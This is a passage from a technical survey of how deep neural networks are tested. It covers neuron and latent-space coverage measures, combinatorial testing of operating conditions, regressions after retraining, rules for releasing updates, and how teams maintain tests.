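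NLC is based on covariance. For neurons a and b, the covariance over a test suite is:

cov(a, b) = average of (a − ā)(b − b̄)

Here ā and b̄ are the neurons' average activations. The covariance is positive if the two neurons tend to be high together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which measures how widely its activations spread. For a layer l with m neurons, NLC averages the absolute values of all the covariances, and the network's score is the sum over its layers:

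NLCₗ = (1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

NLC = Σₗ NLCₗ

The damaged distance network shows the advantage. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) already give 100% neuron coverage, so adding (5, 2), which reveals the damage, cannot raise it. But adding (5, 2) raises NLC for the two neurons from 0.25 to about 0.74, because it spreads the first neuron's activations much more widely.

### Can coverage go down?

In ordinary testing, adding a test never lowers coverage, because the code that earlier tests ran still counts as covered. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that adding tests can lower NLC. In their example, two tests produce activations of +10 and −10 in a single neuron. The average is 0, so the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5.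 The score falls by 37.5%, even though the larger suite may find more faults.

As a repair, Yuan and colleagues had proposed updating the score only when a new test raises it and ignoring the test otherwise. The final score then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score reaches 100 and adding +5 and −5 has no effect. If +5 and −5 come first, the score rises to 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it only to 62.5.

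Kim and colleagues measured how much input order affects NLC by shuffling the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets 20 times and calculating the score for three networks on each. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 0.84% to 4.22% of the highest score on CIFAR-10 and 7.46% to 10.42% on ImageNet. A tester comparing two suites could easily mistake a gap of that size for a real difference between them. Leaving out the repair and calculating the covariances over the whole suite at once would remove the dependence on order, but the score could then fall as the suite grows.

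NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot convert it into a percentage or tell how much remains to cover. It depends on the scale of the activations too. Multiplying the activations of one ReLU layer by 10 and dividing the next layer's incoming weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but makes that layer's contribution to NLC 100 times larger. In the experiments, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every case, so the score mostly described that layer, although it is meant to describe all of them. Reporting each layer separately would solve this problem, but testers would no longer have a single overall score.

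Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which better reflects how the neurons vary together. The determinant takes more computation, and they concede that it would not fix the basic problems. Kim and Yoo, two members of the team, had earlier devised the surprise measures, which compete with NLC. Adding tests to a suite cannot lower its surprise coverage, because the measure counts the buckets that the tests have covered.

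### How should anyone rank the test suites?

The 2026 critique also disputes the evidence that NLC is better than older criteria. Yuan and colleagues had decided in advance which suites were better and checked which criteria ranked them the same way. In one comparison, they took 1,000 of the 10,000 images in a test set and added adversarial noise that did not change the network's answers. They assumed that the full test set was better than these 1,000 altered images, and only NLC gave the full set the higher score.

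Kim and colleagues reply that the noise moves images closer to the borders where the network's answer changes, which can make the images more useful. In a check with 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 classifier, images with such noise killed 46 mutants and the original test set killed 44. This supports their objection only weakly, because the difference is two mutants and they describe adding noise to the whole original test set, not to a tenth of it.

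They are right, more generally, that high coverage and frequent failures need not go together, because a suite made up entirely of adversarial examples may find many failures while leaving most ordinary behaviour untested. They recommend comparing criteria on real faults that developers have made, or on artificial ones until a good collection of real faults exists. Another option is to use a series of suites, each containing all the tests in the one before, so that it is clear which suite is stronger.

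### Which uses survive?

None of the coverage measures works as a rule for when to stop testing. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought neuron coverage close to 100%, and reports that unusual failures remained after that point. Pei and colleagues ran all 10,000 MNIST test images through three digit classifiers and reached only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% coverage. Testing until coverage was full would therefore have ended far too early in the first case and would not have ended after 10,000 images in the second. Unrecognisable images can also inflate coverage.

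Even a test set with full neuron coverage can miss conditions the network will face. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) warns that a test set may reach high coverage because it shares the training set's biases. If the taxiing network's training photographs include no snow, for example, test pictures of bare runways may activate all its neurons without testing how it handles snow.

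Coverage measures may give a rough idea of variety when comparing suites of equal size on the same network, but they do not reliably indicate how well a suite finds faults. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) found that many of them were not sensitive to either the variety of behaviour a suite exercises or its ability to detect defects. There is somewhat better evidence for geometric diversity, which can be measured without access to the network.

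Neuron coverage is most defensible as a guide for a search. A fuzzer needs a rule for deciding which altered images to keep, and Pei and colleagues found that including neuron coverage in DeepXplore's objective tended to make its images more varied. The measure behind the rule does not need a maximum value. A poor rule wastes computing time but gives no false assurance if someone checks each failure the search reports. Kim and colleagues consider the experiments that used NLC to guide a search properly designed, but not the experiments that ranked test suites.

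Simpler methods can find more failures than a search guided by coverage. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared coverage-guided generation with attacks that use derivatives to change an input so that the network answers wrongly. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang and colleagues, 2022) repeated and extended that work on four datasets and nine networks. The derivative-based attacks found more failures, and retraining on examples that raised coverage worked no better than retraining on other examples. A tester who only wants adversarial failures therefore has little reason to measure coverage. Coverage could still help a search that uses realistic changes such as blur or rotation, where variety matters more than the number of failures.

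## Can coverage be measured on the inputs instead of the network?

Neuron coverage can differ widely between two networks even when the tests are identical. Byun compares a network whose neurons mostly use the sigmoid function, which outputs only positive numbers, with one that mostly uses tanh, which outputs numbers between −1 and 1. At a threshold of 0, a handful of images covers nearly all the neurons in the sigmoid network but far fewer in the tanh network. This difference comes from the choice of function, so it doesn't show how thorough the tests are.

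Testers can measure coverage on the inputs. They describe each input by a few features, cut each feature into ranges, and count which combinations of ranges the tests contain. For handwritten digits, the features might be slant (left, upright or right) and stroke thickness (thin, medium or thick), which makes nine combinations. A suite with thin left-leaning digits, medium upright ones and thick right-leaning ones covers three of the nine. The score stays the same when developers retrain or replace the network, and testers can calculate it before anyone labels the images.

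The hard part is choosing the features. Some researchers let a generative model learn them from the training data, and others have engineers name them.

### Manifold Combination Coverage

*Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* first proposed using the latent space of a VAE for this purpose, and Byun's thesis developed the idea into Manifold Combination Coverage (MCC). The VAE's encoder, q, compresses an image x into d numbers, which serve as its features. The tester cuts the range of each number into k sections, placing the cuts so that every section holds an equal share of the training images. If a feature follows the standard bell-shaped distribution and k is 4, the cuts fall at −0.67, 0 and 0.67. The sections form a grid of kᵈ cells, and each image belongs to one cell. For a test suite T:

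MCC(T) = (number of different cells that contain q(x) for some x in T) / kᵈ

Byun illustrates this with 45 handwritten digits and two features, each divided into ten sections, which makes 100 cells. The digits landed in 34 different cells, so the coverage is 34%. The other 11 digits did not add coverage because each shared a cell with a digit already counted. For example, two of the suite's four 1s look very similar and fell into the same cell. A finer grid might separate them, and a much coarser one would put all four together. Byun suggests matching the number of cells to the testing budget, so a tester who can run 100 tests might use 100 cells.

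A tester can also find out what kind of input to collect for an empty cell by decoding a point in the cell into an image. Byun did this for three empty cells. The point (0.3, 0.2) became a 0 that was visibly different from the six nearby 0s in the suite.

### MCC against neuron measures on nine networks

Byun compared MCC with several white-box criteria, using three networks for each of three tasks: classifying MNIST digits, classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, and predicting steering angles from dashboard pictures in Udacity's driving dataset. For each criterion, Byun went through the same pool of images in the same order and kept an image only if it raised coverage, up to 10,000 images. MCC used seven features with five or six sections each, which makes 78,125 or 279,936 cells. Even 10,000 images in separate cells would cover only 12.8% of the smaller grid, so full coverage could not have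 been the stopping rule in this experiment, and in practice MCC filtered out near-duplicates.

The table gives the share of chosen images that exposed a failure. Each range covers the three networks for a task and, for MCC, both grids.

| Task | Random choice | MCC | Best white-box criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.0–11.5% | 7.1–7.7% | 20.7–26.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.2–11.4% | 11.2–11.7% | 11.4–17.8% |
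| Udacity | 16.0–17.4% | 30.9–65.0% | 20.4–35.4% |

(The CIFAR-10 range for random choice leaves out one figure, 1.1%, which looks like a misprint for 11.1%.)

MCC therefore did worse than chance on digits, no better than chance on photographs, and about two to four times better than chance on driving. The best white-box criterion on the first two tasks was distance-based surprise, which Byun did not apply to the driving networks. Byun attributes the driving result to the test pictures, which were deliberately taken from a different environment than the training pictures. Criteria that favour unfamiliar inputs did well on that task. On digits, where the test pool was more like the training data, images that were unusual according to the VAE were apparently not especially hard for the network.

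Byun also scored how closely the mix of correct answers in each suite matched the expected mix, with 1 for a perfect match. On the driving task, random suites scored about 0.64 and MCC suites 0.76 to 0.81, higher than nearly all the white-box suites. Byun concludes that MCC builds balanced suites better than white-box criteria do. The evidence comes mainly from the driving task, because random suites already scored at least 0.97 on the other two tasks and MCC rarely improved on that. When Byun retrained the networks on the chosen images, MCC did slightly worse than the white-box criteria on average, but most of the differences were tiny.

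### Covering three features at a time

Dividing each of ten input features into ten ranges gives 10¹⁰ combinations, and a team running a million tests a day would need about 27 years to test each combination once.

Combinatorial testing, an established method for ordinary software, makes the problem smaller by covering only the combinations of a few features at a time. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, report that interactions among six or fewer factors seem to be enough to trigger most software failures. If a tester wants every combination of ranges for every group of t features, the number of combinations is:

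C(d, t) × kᵗ

Here C(d, t) is the number of ways to choose t features out of d. With ten features, there are 120 groups of three, and each group has 10³ combinations of ranges, or 120,000 in total. Each test covers one combination from each group, or 120 combinations, so the suite needs at least 1,000 tests. A real suite usually needs more because its tests repeat some combinations.

The evidence about six factors comes from programs with named parameters, such as the settings of a web server. It may not apply to the features a VAE learns, because a network's failure could depend on many of them together.

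### Input Distribution Coverage

Dola (2023), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, applies combinatorial testing to a VAE's latent space. The measure, which Dola developed with Matthew Dwyer and Mary Lou Soffa, is called Input Distribution Coverage (IDC). A filter first removes test inputs that do not resemble the training data, so that invalid images cannot raise the score. The encoder then turns each remaining input into a list of features. IDC ignores features that barely vary from one image to the next, because a VAE with more room than it needs leaves some of them almost unused. It cuts each of the others into ranges of equal probability, usually 20 in Dola's experiments, and calculates:

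IDC(T) = (t-way combinations found in the accepted tests) / (feasible t-way combinations)

Some combinations are infeasible because images are seldom extreme in several ways at once. With two features, 99% of a VAE's latent distribution lies no more than about 3.2 from the centre. Every point in a cell where both features exceed 3 is more than √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2, from the centre, so no likely image falls in that cell. IDC leaves such combinations out of the denominator.

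To check whether the score reflects variety, Dola used dSprites, a set of 737,280 artificial images of squares, ellipses and hearts. Its makers varied shape, size, rotation and position systematically, so each image's true features are known. A suite with the two smallest sizes had a median three-way coverage of 60.6%. Adding about 12,300 images of a third size raised this to 70.9%, while adding 221,000 images of the same two sizes raised it to only 63.2%. The smaller, more varied addition raised coverage more in 585 of 750 such comparisons. Rotation was the exception, partly because a square turned by 90 degrees looks the same.

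IDC also detects gaps that mutation testing misses. Dola split the MNIST test set into digits that lean left and digits that lean right. The left-leaning digits alone killed every mutant, as did the whole test set, but their IDC was only 36%, compared with 59% for the whole set. In another experiment, Dola added batches of 1,000 images to a test set, with each batch altered in a different way. IDC rose by at least 1% in 20 of 25 cases, compared with 17 for distance-based surprise coverage and 6 for strong neuron activation coverage.

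### Does a higher score mean more faults found?

Dola reports rank correlations of 0.99 to 1 between IDC and the number of failures a suite exposes. However, each suite contained all the images in the previous one plus more, so neither number could fall from one suite to the next.

*TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) tested IDC independently on eight combinations of network and dataset, including ImageNet. It counted groups of similar failures as faults, using the clustering method of Aghababaeyan and colleagues. It again found correlations of at least 0.99, and again compared subsets of very different sizes. Likelihood-based surprise coverage correlated just as strongly in this comparison but then proved ineffective at predicting the faults that test sets would find. A near-perfect correlation of this kind therefore does little to distinguish good measures from bad ones.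 Byun's comparison of criteria on a shared pool is more relevant to a tester with a fixed budget, and there latent-space coverage helped on only one task in three.

The relation between IDC and faults also differed in shape from network to network and was curved for several, so 60% coverage does not mean that a suite finds 60% of the faults. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues propose fitting a curve for each network. They draw many subsets of the training data, measure each subset's coverage and the share of known faults it finds, and fit the curve to these measurements to predict the share a new test set will find. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from IDC had a typical error of 0.18, compared with 0.09 from a mutation score. Developers have to refit the curve whenever the network changes, which removes the main advantage of measuring coverage on the inputs.

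### Generating a suite that covers everything

CIT4DNN, also from Dola's thesis, builds a suite with full coverage from the start. It uses a covering array, a table in which each row assigns a range to every feature. Together, the rows contain every feasible three-way combination of ranges. For each row, the tool picks a value within each range and decodes the result into an image. Shuffling the table's columns produces new images with little computation and preserves the coverage. With two features, for example, the point (−0.3, 3.0) becomes (3.0, −0.3), which decodes into a different image.

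TaxiNet, one of Dola's five datasets, contains runway pictures for a taxiing aircraft. The VAE described them with eight features, which form 56 sets of three. With 20 ranges per feature, each set has 8,000 combinations, for a total of 448,000 including infeasible ones. CIT4DNN covered all the feasible combinations with about 13,500 images in 13 seconds. Random sampling from the same VAE needed about 97,000 images and 124 seconds.

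The difference is much greater for rare images. Dola compared the two methods on digits from a part of the latent space that random sampling reaches only about once in 10,000 attempts. CIT4DNN covered every three-way combination there in 74 seconds with about 16,000 images. Random sampling drew 1.5 billion points in an hour and covered 88% of the combinations.

The share of images that produced apparent failures was also higher among rare images for digits (20%, up from 5%) and runway pictures (17%, up from 13%), but stayed at 6% for driving-simulator images. Dola had no labels for the generated images, so she counted a failure whenever two networks disagreed. She checked realism only for images from the most common 99% of the latent distribution, so some of the extra disagreements may come from images that no person could read.

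### Operating conditions that engineers can name

Engineers can also choose the features themselves. For a driving system they might list weather, lighting and road type, and aim to test every condition in which the car is supposed to work. The car industry calls this set of conditions the operational design domain. Four kinds of weather, three of lighting and three of road make 36 combinations. If the engineers settle for every pair, there are 33 pairs to cover, and 12 tests are enough:

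| | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | motorway | city street | country road |
| Rain | city street | country road | motorway |
| Fog | country road | motorway | city street |
| Snow | motorway | city street | country road |

Every road type appears in every row and column of the table, so each occurs with every kind of weather and with every kind of lighting. The table leaves out 24 triples, including fog at dusk on a country road. In practice, each entry also needs many pictures, since one photograph of a foggy motorway at dusk shows only one arrangement of vehicles.

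The savings grow with the list. Ten conditions with four values each make 1,048,576 full combinations but only 7,680 three-way ones.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues stress that the value of combinatorial testing depends on how well engineers choose the parameters and their values. If nobody lists low sun as a condition, a test suite can reach 100% coverage without any pictures of it. Someone also has to record the conditions for every photograph, although a simulator can do this automatically. For broad tasks, even listing the parameters may be impractical. Dola gives the example of ImageNet, whose thousand categories would each need their own features.

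Guo and colleagues describe two intermediate approaches, LV-CIT and ATOM, for testing networks that give an image several labels at once. Both aim to cover each combination of labels, such as a bus, a bicycle and a pedestrian in the same picture. Another intermediate approach, DeepHyperion-CS, uses features that people have named but a program can measure. For digits, these are brightness, orientation and the number of pen movements.

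Dola used DeepHyperion-CS to test whether varying latent features also varies the named ones. In less than three minutes, CIT4DNN produced common and rare digits that together covered more combinations of the three named features than the digits DeepHyperion-CS produced in an hour. This is encouraging, but digits are among the simplest images used in testing, and three features describe little of what can vary in a street scene.

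### What can a person learn from a gap?

A tester can learn more from an empty MCC cell than from an inactive neuron, because the cell can be decoded into an image. But the image may not be useful. In a two-feature latent space for MNIST, Byun shows an area where 4s and 9s mix, and an image decoded from there may look like both. If nobody writes such a figure, the tester can't fill the cell with a valid digit, but MCC still counts the cell in the total.

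Gaps in IDC are harder to picture. A missing three-way combination fixes the ranges of three features and leaves the others free, so it decodes into many images, and the tester has to work out what they have in common.

When coverage is measured against a list of named conditions, testers can describe a gap directly, such as "no pictures of fog at dusk on a country road", and then take the missing pictures. A certifier can also check a dataset against the list without trusting a neural network.

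### Latent features without a clear meaning

A VAE learns whatever features help it rebuild its training images, and *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* acknowledges that nobody controls whether people can understand them. Dola found a feature for slant by changing one latent number at a time and looking at the resulting digits. The same method did not yield recognisable features for clothing images, so Dola divided those by type of garment instead.

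A tester could use a vision-language model to sort photographs by weather and lighting, or to name the features behind a coverage score. The 2026 tool Detect similarly uses one to interpret the channels of an image generator. People would still need to check a sample of the model's answers.

### Coverage that depends on another trained network

MCC and IDC depend on the encoder rather than on the network under test. Byun's VAEs had 13 to 38 million parameters, while the largest of the nine networks tested with them had fewer than one million.

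The choice of encoder can change the coverage score considerably. Dola trained four VAEs on CIFAR-10 and found that they used 11, 11, 25 and 63 informative features. With 20 ranges per feature, 11 features give 1.3 million three-way combinations and 63 give 318 million, including infeasible ones. The VAE with 63 features produced the highest coverage percentages for the same test images. A score of 60% therefore means little unless the tester names the encoder, and two teams can compare scores only if they use the same one.

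IDC's filter is another source of variation. Dola ran three filters on the same 2,000 generated images, and they accepted 1,628, 1,686 and 1,845 of them. The filter also takes up most of the running time. For 10,000 digits, the most accurate filter took over two hours, while encoding the digits took less than two seconds with the faster VAEs. A faster filter cut the total time for CIFAR-10 from about three hours to 15 minutes.

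One reply is that a fixed encoder, even an imperfect one, lets developers measure coverage the same way each time they retrain the network. This works for tracking progress on one project, but it does not show that they are measuring the right things.

### Hazards that are missing from the data

If the taxiing network's training photographs include no snow, neither MCC nor IDC has an empty cell that represents snow. If a tester adds a photograph of a snowy runway, MCC places it in whichever cell the encoder assigns, which may already be covered. IDC's filter may reject the photograph as unfamiliar, so that a useful test adds nothing to the score.

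CIT4DNN's rare images do not solve this, because they are unusual combinations of features that the VAE has already learned. Tests for an entirely new kind of hazard have to come from another source. Unusual combinations can still matter, though. Dola cites a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect the white side of a lorry trailer against a bright sky. White trailers and bright skies are both common, and a suite that covers combinations could include both in one image.

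An encoder trained on a much larger collection of images would probably separate snow from bare tarmac. Aghababaeyan and colleagues have already used a network trained on ImageNet to measure the diversity of test suites, although Guo and colleagues' 2025 survey describes both MCC and IDC as using VAEs that learn from the training inputs. A better encoder would not be enough, because the tester also uses the training images to set the ranges. The reference images would have to include snow before an empty cell could represent it. An engineer would therefore have to think of snow first, and could then simply add it to the list of named conditions.

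## What happens to test results when the network is retrained?

Coverage measured on the inputs remains valid after retraining, but most other test evidence comes from running one version of the network, and the retrained version may behave differently on any input.

With ordinary code, a tester can often work out what a change affects. If a programmer corrects the plus sign in the "else" part of the distance program, only inputs that reach that part can give a different output. If x1 is larger than x2 in 600 of the suite's 1,000 tests, the tester can keep those results and rerun only the other 400.

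Retraining has no such boundary. Take a model with a single weight, w, that multiplies its input by w. Its two training examples require 1 for the input 1 and 2 for the input 2, so training settles on w = 1. A developer then adds a third example, which requires 6 for the input 3. The weight with the smallest total squared error is now:

w = (1×1 + 2×2 + 3×6) / (1² + 2² + 3²) = 23/14 ≈ 1.64

The input 1 now gives 1.64, so training on the new example has worsened an output that was not meant to change. A DNN has enough weights to fit all three examples, but each weight still affects the outputs for many inputs, and training adjusts the weights together.

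*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) lists this entanglement among the reasons learned systems cost so much to maintain. It sums up the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and applies the rule to learning settings and sampling methods as well as data.

Developers often make such changes. *Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (Amershi, Begel and colleagues, 2019) studied teams at Microsoft through 14 interviews and 551 survey responses. It divides the work into nine stages: setting model requirements, collecting data, cleaning it, labelling it, choosing features, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. Evaluation or monitoring can send a team back to any earlier stage. For example, if photographs from real runways differ from the training pictures, the team collects more photographs and repeats the later stages.

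### Which results can a tester keep?

Test images and their labels remain usable after retraining, because the aircraft's true distance from the centreline does not depend on the network. Accuracy, neuron coverage, surprise scores, mutation scores, and statistical and formal guarantees apply only to the weights they were computed for. Byun also warns that an input generated to make one network fail may not make its successor fail.

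Byun's comparison of sigmoid and tanh networks shows why an old coverage score is no benchmark for a new network. The scores can differ even when the two networks compute exactly the same function, because:

sigmoid(z) = (1 + tanh(z/2)) / 2

A developer can replace every sigmoid neuron in a layer with a tanh neuron, halve its incoming weights and bias, and adjust the next layer to compensate, without changing the network's outputs. The table shows four such neurons under two tests, where z is a neuron's weighted sum plus its bias.

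| Neuron | z in the sigmoid network | Sigmoid activations | Tanh activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, then 2 | 0.73, 0.88 | 0.46, 0.76 |
| B | −1, then −2 | 0.27, 0.12 | −0.46, −0.76 |
| C | −2, then 1 | 0.12, 0.73 | −0.76, 0.46 |
| D | −1, then −1 | 0.27, 0.27 | −0.46, −0.46 |

At a threshold of 0, the tests cover all four sigmoid neurons but only two of the tanh neurons, A and C. Coverage falls from 100% to 50% although the tests and the outputs are identical.

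Measuring coverage again for every candidate network takes a lot of computation, which grows with the number of neurons, tests and networks. A team with 10,000 tests and 50 candidate networks needs 500,000 runs. DeepGauge's range-based measures also use the training data, so a million training images would add 50 million runs. Byun notes that the DeepGauge experiments used a cluster with 196 gigabytes of memory per machine.

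### New errors behind an unchanged score

Accuracy is easy to recalculate, but it can hide most of what has changed. Suppose two versions of a network each get 9,500 of 10,000 test images right:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 |
| Old version wrong | 200 | 300 |

Suppose the old and retrained versions of a network are both 95% accurate on the same 10,000 test images, but the new one fails on 200 images that the old one handled correctly. These failures are called regressions, or negative flips, and their share of all the test images, here 2%, is the negative flip rate. The new version also corrects 200 of the old one's errors, but these improvements may not make up for the regressions. If the regressions are all pictures of the runway at dusk, an aircraft that uses the network has lost an ability that its operators relied on.

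*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measured regressions on ImageNet. It compared two copies of ResNet-152, a large image network, that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences are regressions, replacing one copy with the other gives a negative flip rate of 5.2%, or about 2,600 of the 50,000 validation images. Even replacing AlexNet, a much weaker network, with ResNet-152 caused regressions on 3% of the images.

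A tester therefore needs a baseline before blaming a regression on new data. If 5% of images regress after developers add pictures of snow and retrain the network, retraining on the old data alone might have caused just as many regressions.

To compare networks with different error rates, Yan and colleagues divide the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two versions made errors independently. In the example above, the expected rate is 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%, so the relative rate is 2/4.75, or about 42%, which means the two versions share many of their errors but far from all.

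### Training a new version to keep correct answers

Developers can penalise regressions during training. Distillation trains one network to imitate another's outputs. Ordinary distillation from the old version would also copy its mistakes, so Yan and colleagues propose focal distillation, which gives more weight to examples the old version got right:

loss = ordinary error + (α + β × r) × distance between the two versions' outputs

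Here r is 1 if the old version was right on the example and 0 if it was wrong. With α = 1 and β = 5, a given distance counts six times as much when the old answer was right.

They tested this on ResNet-18, a smaller network, by training it twice on the same ImageNet data:

| Method | Error rate of the new version | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Extra weight on examples the old version got right | 29.34% | 5.72% |
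| Focal distillation (better variant) | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Ensembles for both versions | 25.98% | 1.70% |

Focal distillation removed almost two-thirds of the regressions and raised the error rate by only 0.18 percentage points. An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks, which cancels some of the random differences between training runs. But the ensembles had about 16 times as many parameters as a single network, and Yan and colleagues consider them impractical for large-scale use.

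Retraining the same network on the same data is an easy test, since a copy of the old version would have no regressions. Adding classes is harder because the new classes compete with the old ones. After a husky class is added, for example, the new network may label as a husky a picture that the old one safely classified as a wolf. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) reports a negative flip rate of 9.15% when classes were added to an ImageNet classifier in the ordinary way. The two variants of focal distillation lowered it only to 7.55% and 8.09%.

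The paper's own method adds a constant to the scores of all the new classes during training. Suppose a picture of a wolf scores 5 for "wolf" and 4 for the new class "husky", and the constant is 2. Training treats the husky score as 6, so it keeps pushing the two scores apart. The constant is removed when the network is in use, so "wolf" then leads by more than it would after ordinary training. Because this could reduce accuracy on the new classes, the network is also trained to imitate correct answers from a second network, which learned all the classes without the constant. Regressions fell to about 6%, and one variant had a slightly lower overall error rate than ordinary training (32.76% against 32.88%).

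When both versions have the same architecture, developers can also blend their weights, as *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) proposes. For example, averaging an old weight of 0.8 and a new one of 1.0 gives 0.9.

### Deciding whether to release an update

Some regressions remain, so developers need a rule for when to accept a new version. One option is to release it unless the tests detect harm. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) shows that this rule can work badly when a category of inputs has few tests.

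Suppose the test set has 40 pictures of snow. The old version gets 38 right. The new one gets 35 right, because it fails on three that the old version got right and corrects none of the old errors. If each changed result were equally likely to be better or worse, all three would be worse one time in eight. That chance is too high for a conventional significance test to detect harm, so the update passes even though accuracy on snow has fallen by 7.5 percentage points.

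A non-inferiority test accepts an update only if the evidence shows that any loss is smaller than a tolerance set in advance. In one simulation with 32 categories, the "no harm detected" rule released a harmful update in 99.7% of trials, while the non-inferiority rule did so in 2.6%, against a target of 5%. The target doesn't have to become stricter as the number of categories grows, because an update must pass in every category, including the one it harms.

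The stricter rule can also reject good updates. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with digits, it kept the old version every time, even in a set of runs where average accuracy had improved, because there were too few tests to rule out a loss. More labelled images would help, so it is important to choose carefully which ones to label in each cycle.

### Wearing out a test set

A test set also becomes less reliable the more developers use it. Suppose a team trains 100 networks whose true accuracy is 95%. On 10,000 test images, their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.22 percentage points. If the networks' errors are independent, the best of the 100 will typically score about 95.5%, so a team that picks it will overestimate its accuracy by about half a point. With only 200 images, the best will typically score more than 98%. Real networks share many errors, which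 reduces the overestimate, but developers can increase it by studying the test failures and collecting similar images for training.

A new test set can reveal how much bias has built up. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the networks ranked in nearly the same order, and gains on the old test sets came with larger gains on the new ones. If researchers had been fitting their networks to the old test images, later networks should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones.

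Much of the ImageNet drop came from how the researchers chose the new images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, estimated that correcting for this left only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case: The Lost MNIST Digits*, reconstructed 50,000 MNIST test digits that researchers had not been using. Error rates on these digits differed slightly from those on the usual test set, but the ranking of classifiers remained broadly reliable.

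These results are reassuring for large public benchmarks, but less so for a team that checks every candidate network against the same 200 pictures of snow. Such a team can use those pictures for routine checks and keep a separate set for the final decision.

### Keeping a change local

Some researchers try to repair a trained network by changing only a few weights. In *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) identify weights that strongly influence the network's failures and search for better values.

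The damaged distance network needs only one such change. Restoring a weight from −0.9 to −1 turns the first neuron back into ReLU(x1 − x2). For the inputs 2 and 5, this neuron outputs zero before and after the repair, so the old test result still holds. A tester who has recorded the activations can skip all such tests, much as with a code patch.

This advantage shrinks quickly in a larger network. In the digit classifier that Pei and colleagues examined, each image activated about 31% of the neurons. An average neuron is therefore active for about 31% of the images, and changing its outgoing weights can affect the network's output on any of those images. If a repair changes the outgoing weights of ten such neurons that activate independently, it can affect about 98% of the images. The repair may still cause fewer regressions than retraining, but the tester has to rerun nearly all the tests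 to find out.

Another approach is to split a network into modules. Pan and Rajan (2020), in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, divide a trained classifier into one module per class. In a digit classifier, developers can then replace the module for 4s without changing the others. However, the label for each image still depends on how the modules' scores compare. If the new module gives higher scores to digits with closed tops, the classifier may label some 9s as 4s even though the module for 9s hasn't changed, so the tester has to check the whole classifier again.

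Separately built networks have similar problems. Amershi and colleagues note that developers could not add a model for ordering pizza to a general model of English and expect the two to work together. Fixing one component can also make a system worse. Suppose the taxiing network always places the aircraft half a metre too far left, and engineers have tuned the steering to compensate. A corrected network would then make the aircraft steer off-centre. Cao, Xiang and colleagues report in *RegTrieve* that updating one model in a multi-model system often makes the results worse for some inputs.

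Developers can at least test the data and the network's design separately before training. Manke, Wardat and colleagues (2025), in *Mock Deep Testing*, do this with mocks, which are simple stand-ins for parts the tester wants to leave out. Their tool, KUnit, checks data preparation with a small mock network and the network's design with artificial data of the right shape. In one example, a program that predicted truck prices produced meaningless results during training because the developer had forgotten to handle missing values in the data. The mock network exposed this mistake without the real network.

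KUnit found 10 problems in data preparation and 53 in network design across 50 programs from Stack Overflow and GitHub. These are mostly set-up mistakes, such as an unsuitable learning rate or output function. Finding them early can avoid wasted training runs. However, a correctly designed network trained on clean data can still get 200 old images wrong, and KUnit does not check for that.

### What developers report

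The most detailed account, *Test Maintenance for Machine Learning Systems* (Berglund, Grube and colleagues, 2023), draws on interviews with nine employees and the histories of eight tests at Zenseact, a Swedish company that makes software for autonomous driving. Some teams there train the networks, and others build features that use them, such as emergency braking. Retraining often made the feature teams' tests fail. For example, a test might require the car to brake at exactly 20 seconds, but a retrained network might trigger the brakes slightly earlier, which could still be safe. Somebody then had to find out whether the car had become worse or the test was too strict.

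Seven of the eight tests allowed some tolerance. Developers had updated them 56 times in total, and 41 of those updates changed the tolerance. One nine-month-old test accounted for 13 of the 41. Loosening a test may be the right response to a harmless change in timing, but a team that loosens tests after every retraining could gradually accept a real decline. A test that used recorded GPS data to calculate an acceptable braking distance had only one update in five months, which left its tolerance unchanged.

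Employees also discussed replacing fixed limits with statistical measures. One objected that "even if the network statistically improves, it can degrade in one particular sequence". Berglund and colleagues conclude that teams should use statistics but keep tests of critical situations, such as whether emergency braking works. Some failures had nothing to do with retraining. One test kept failing for some team members because their hardware was different, even after a colleague had loosened the test.

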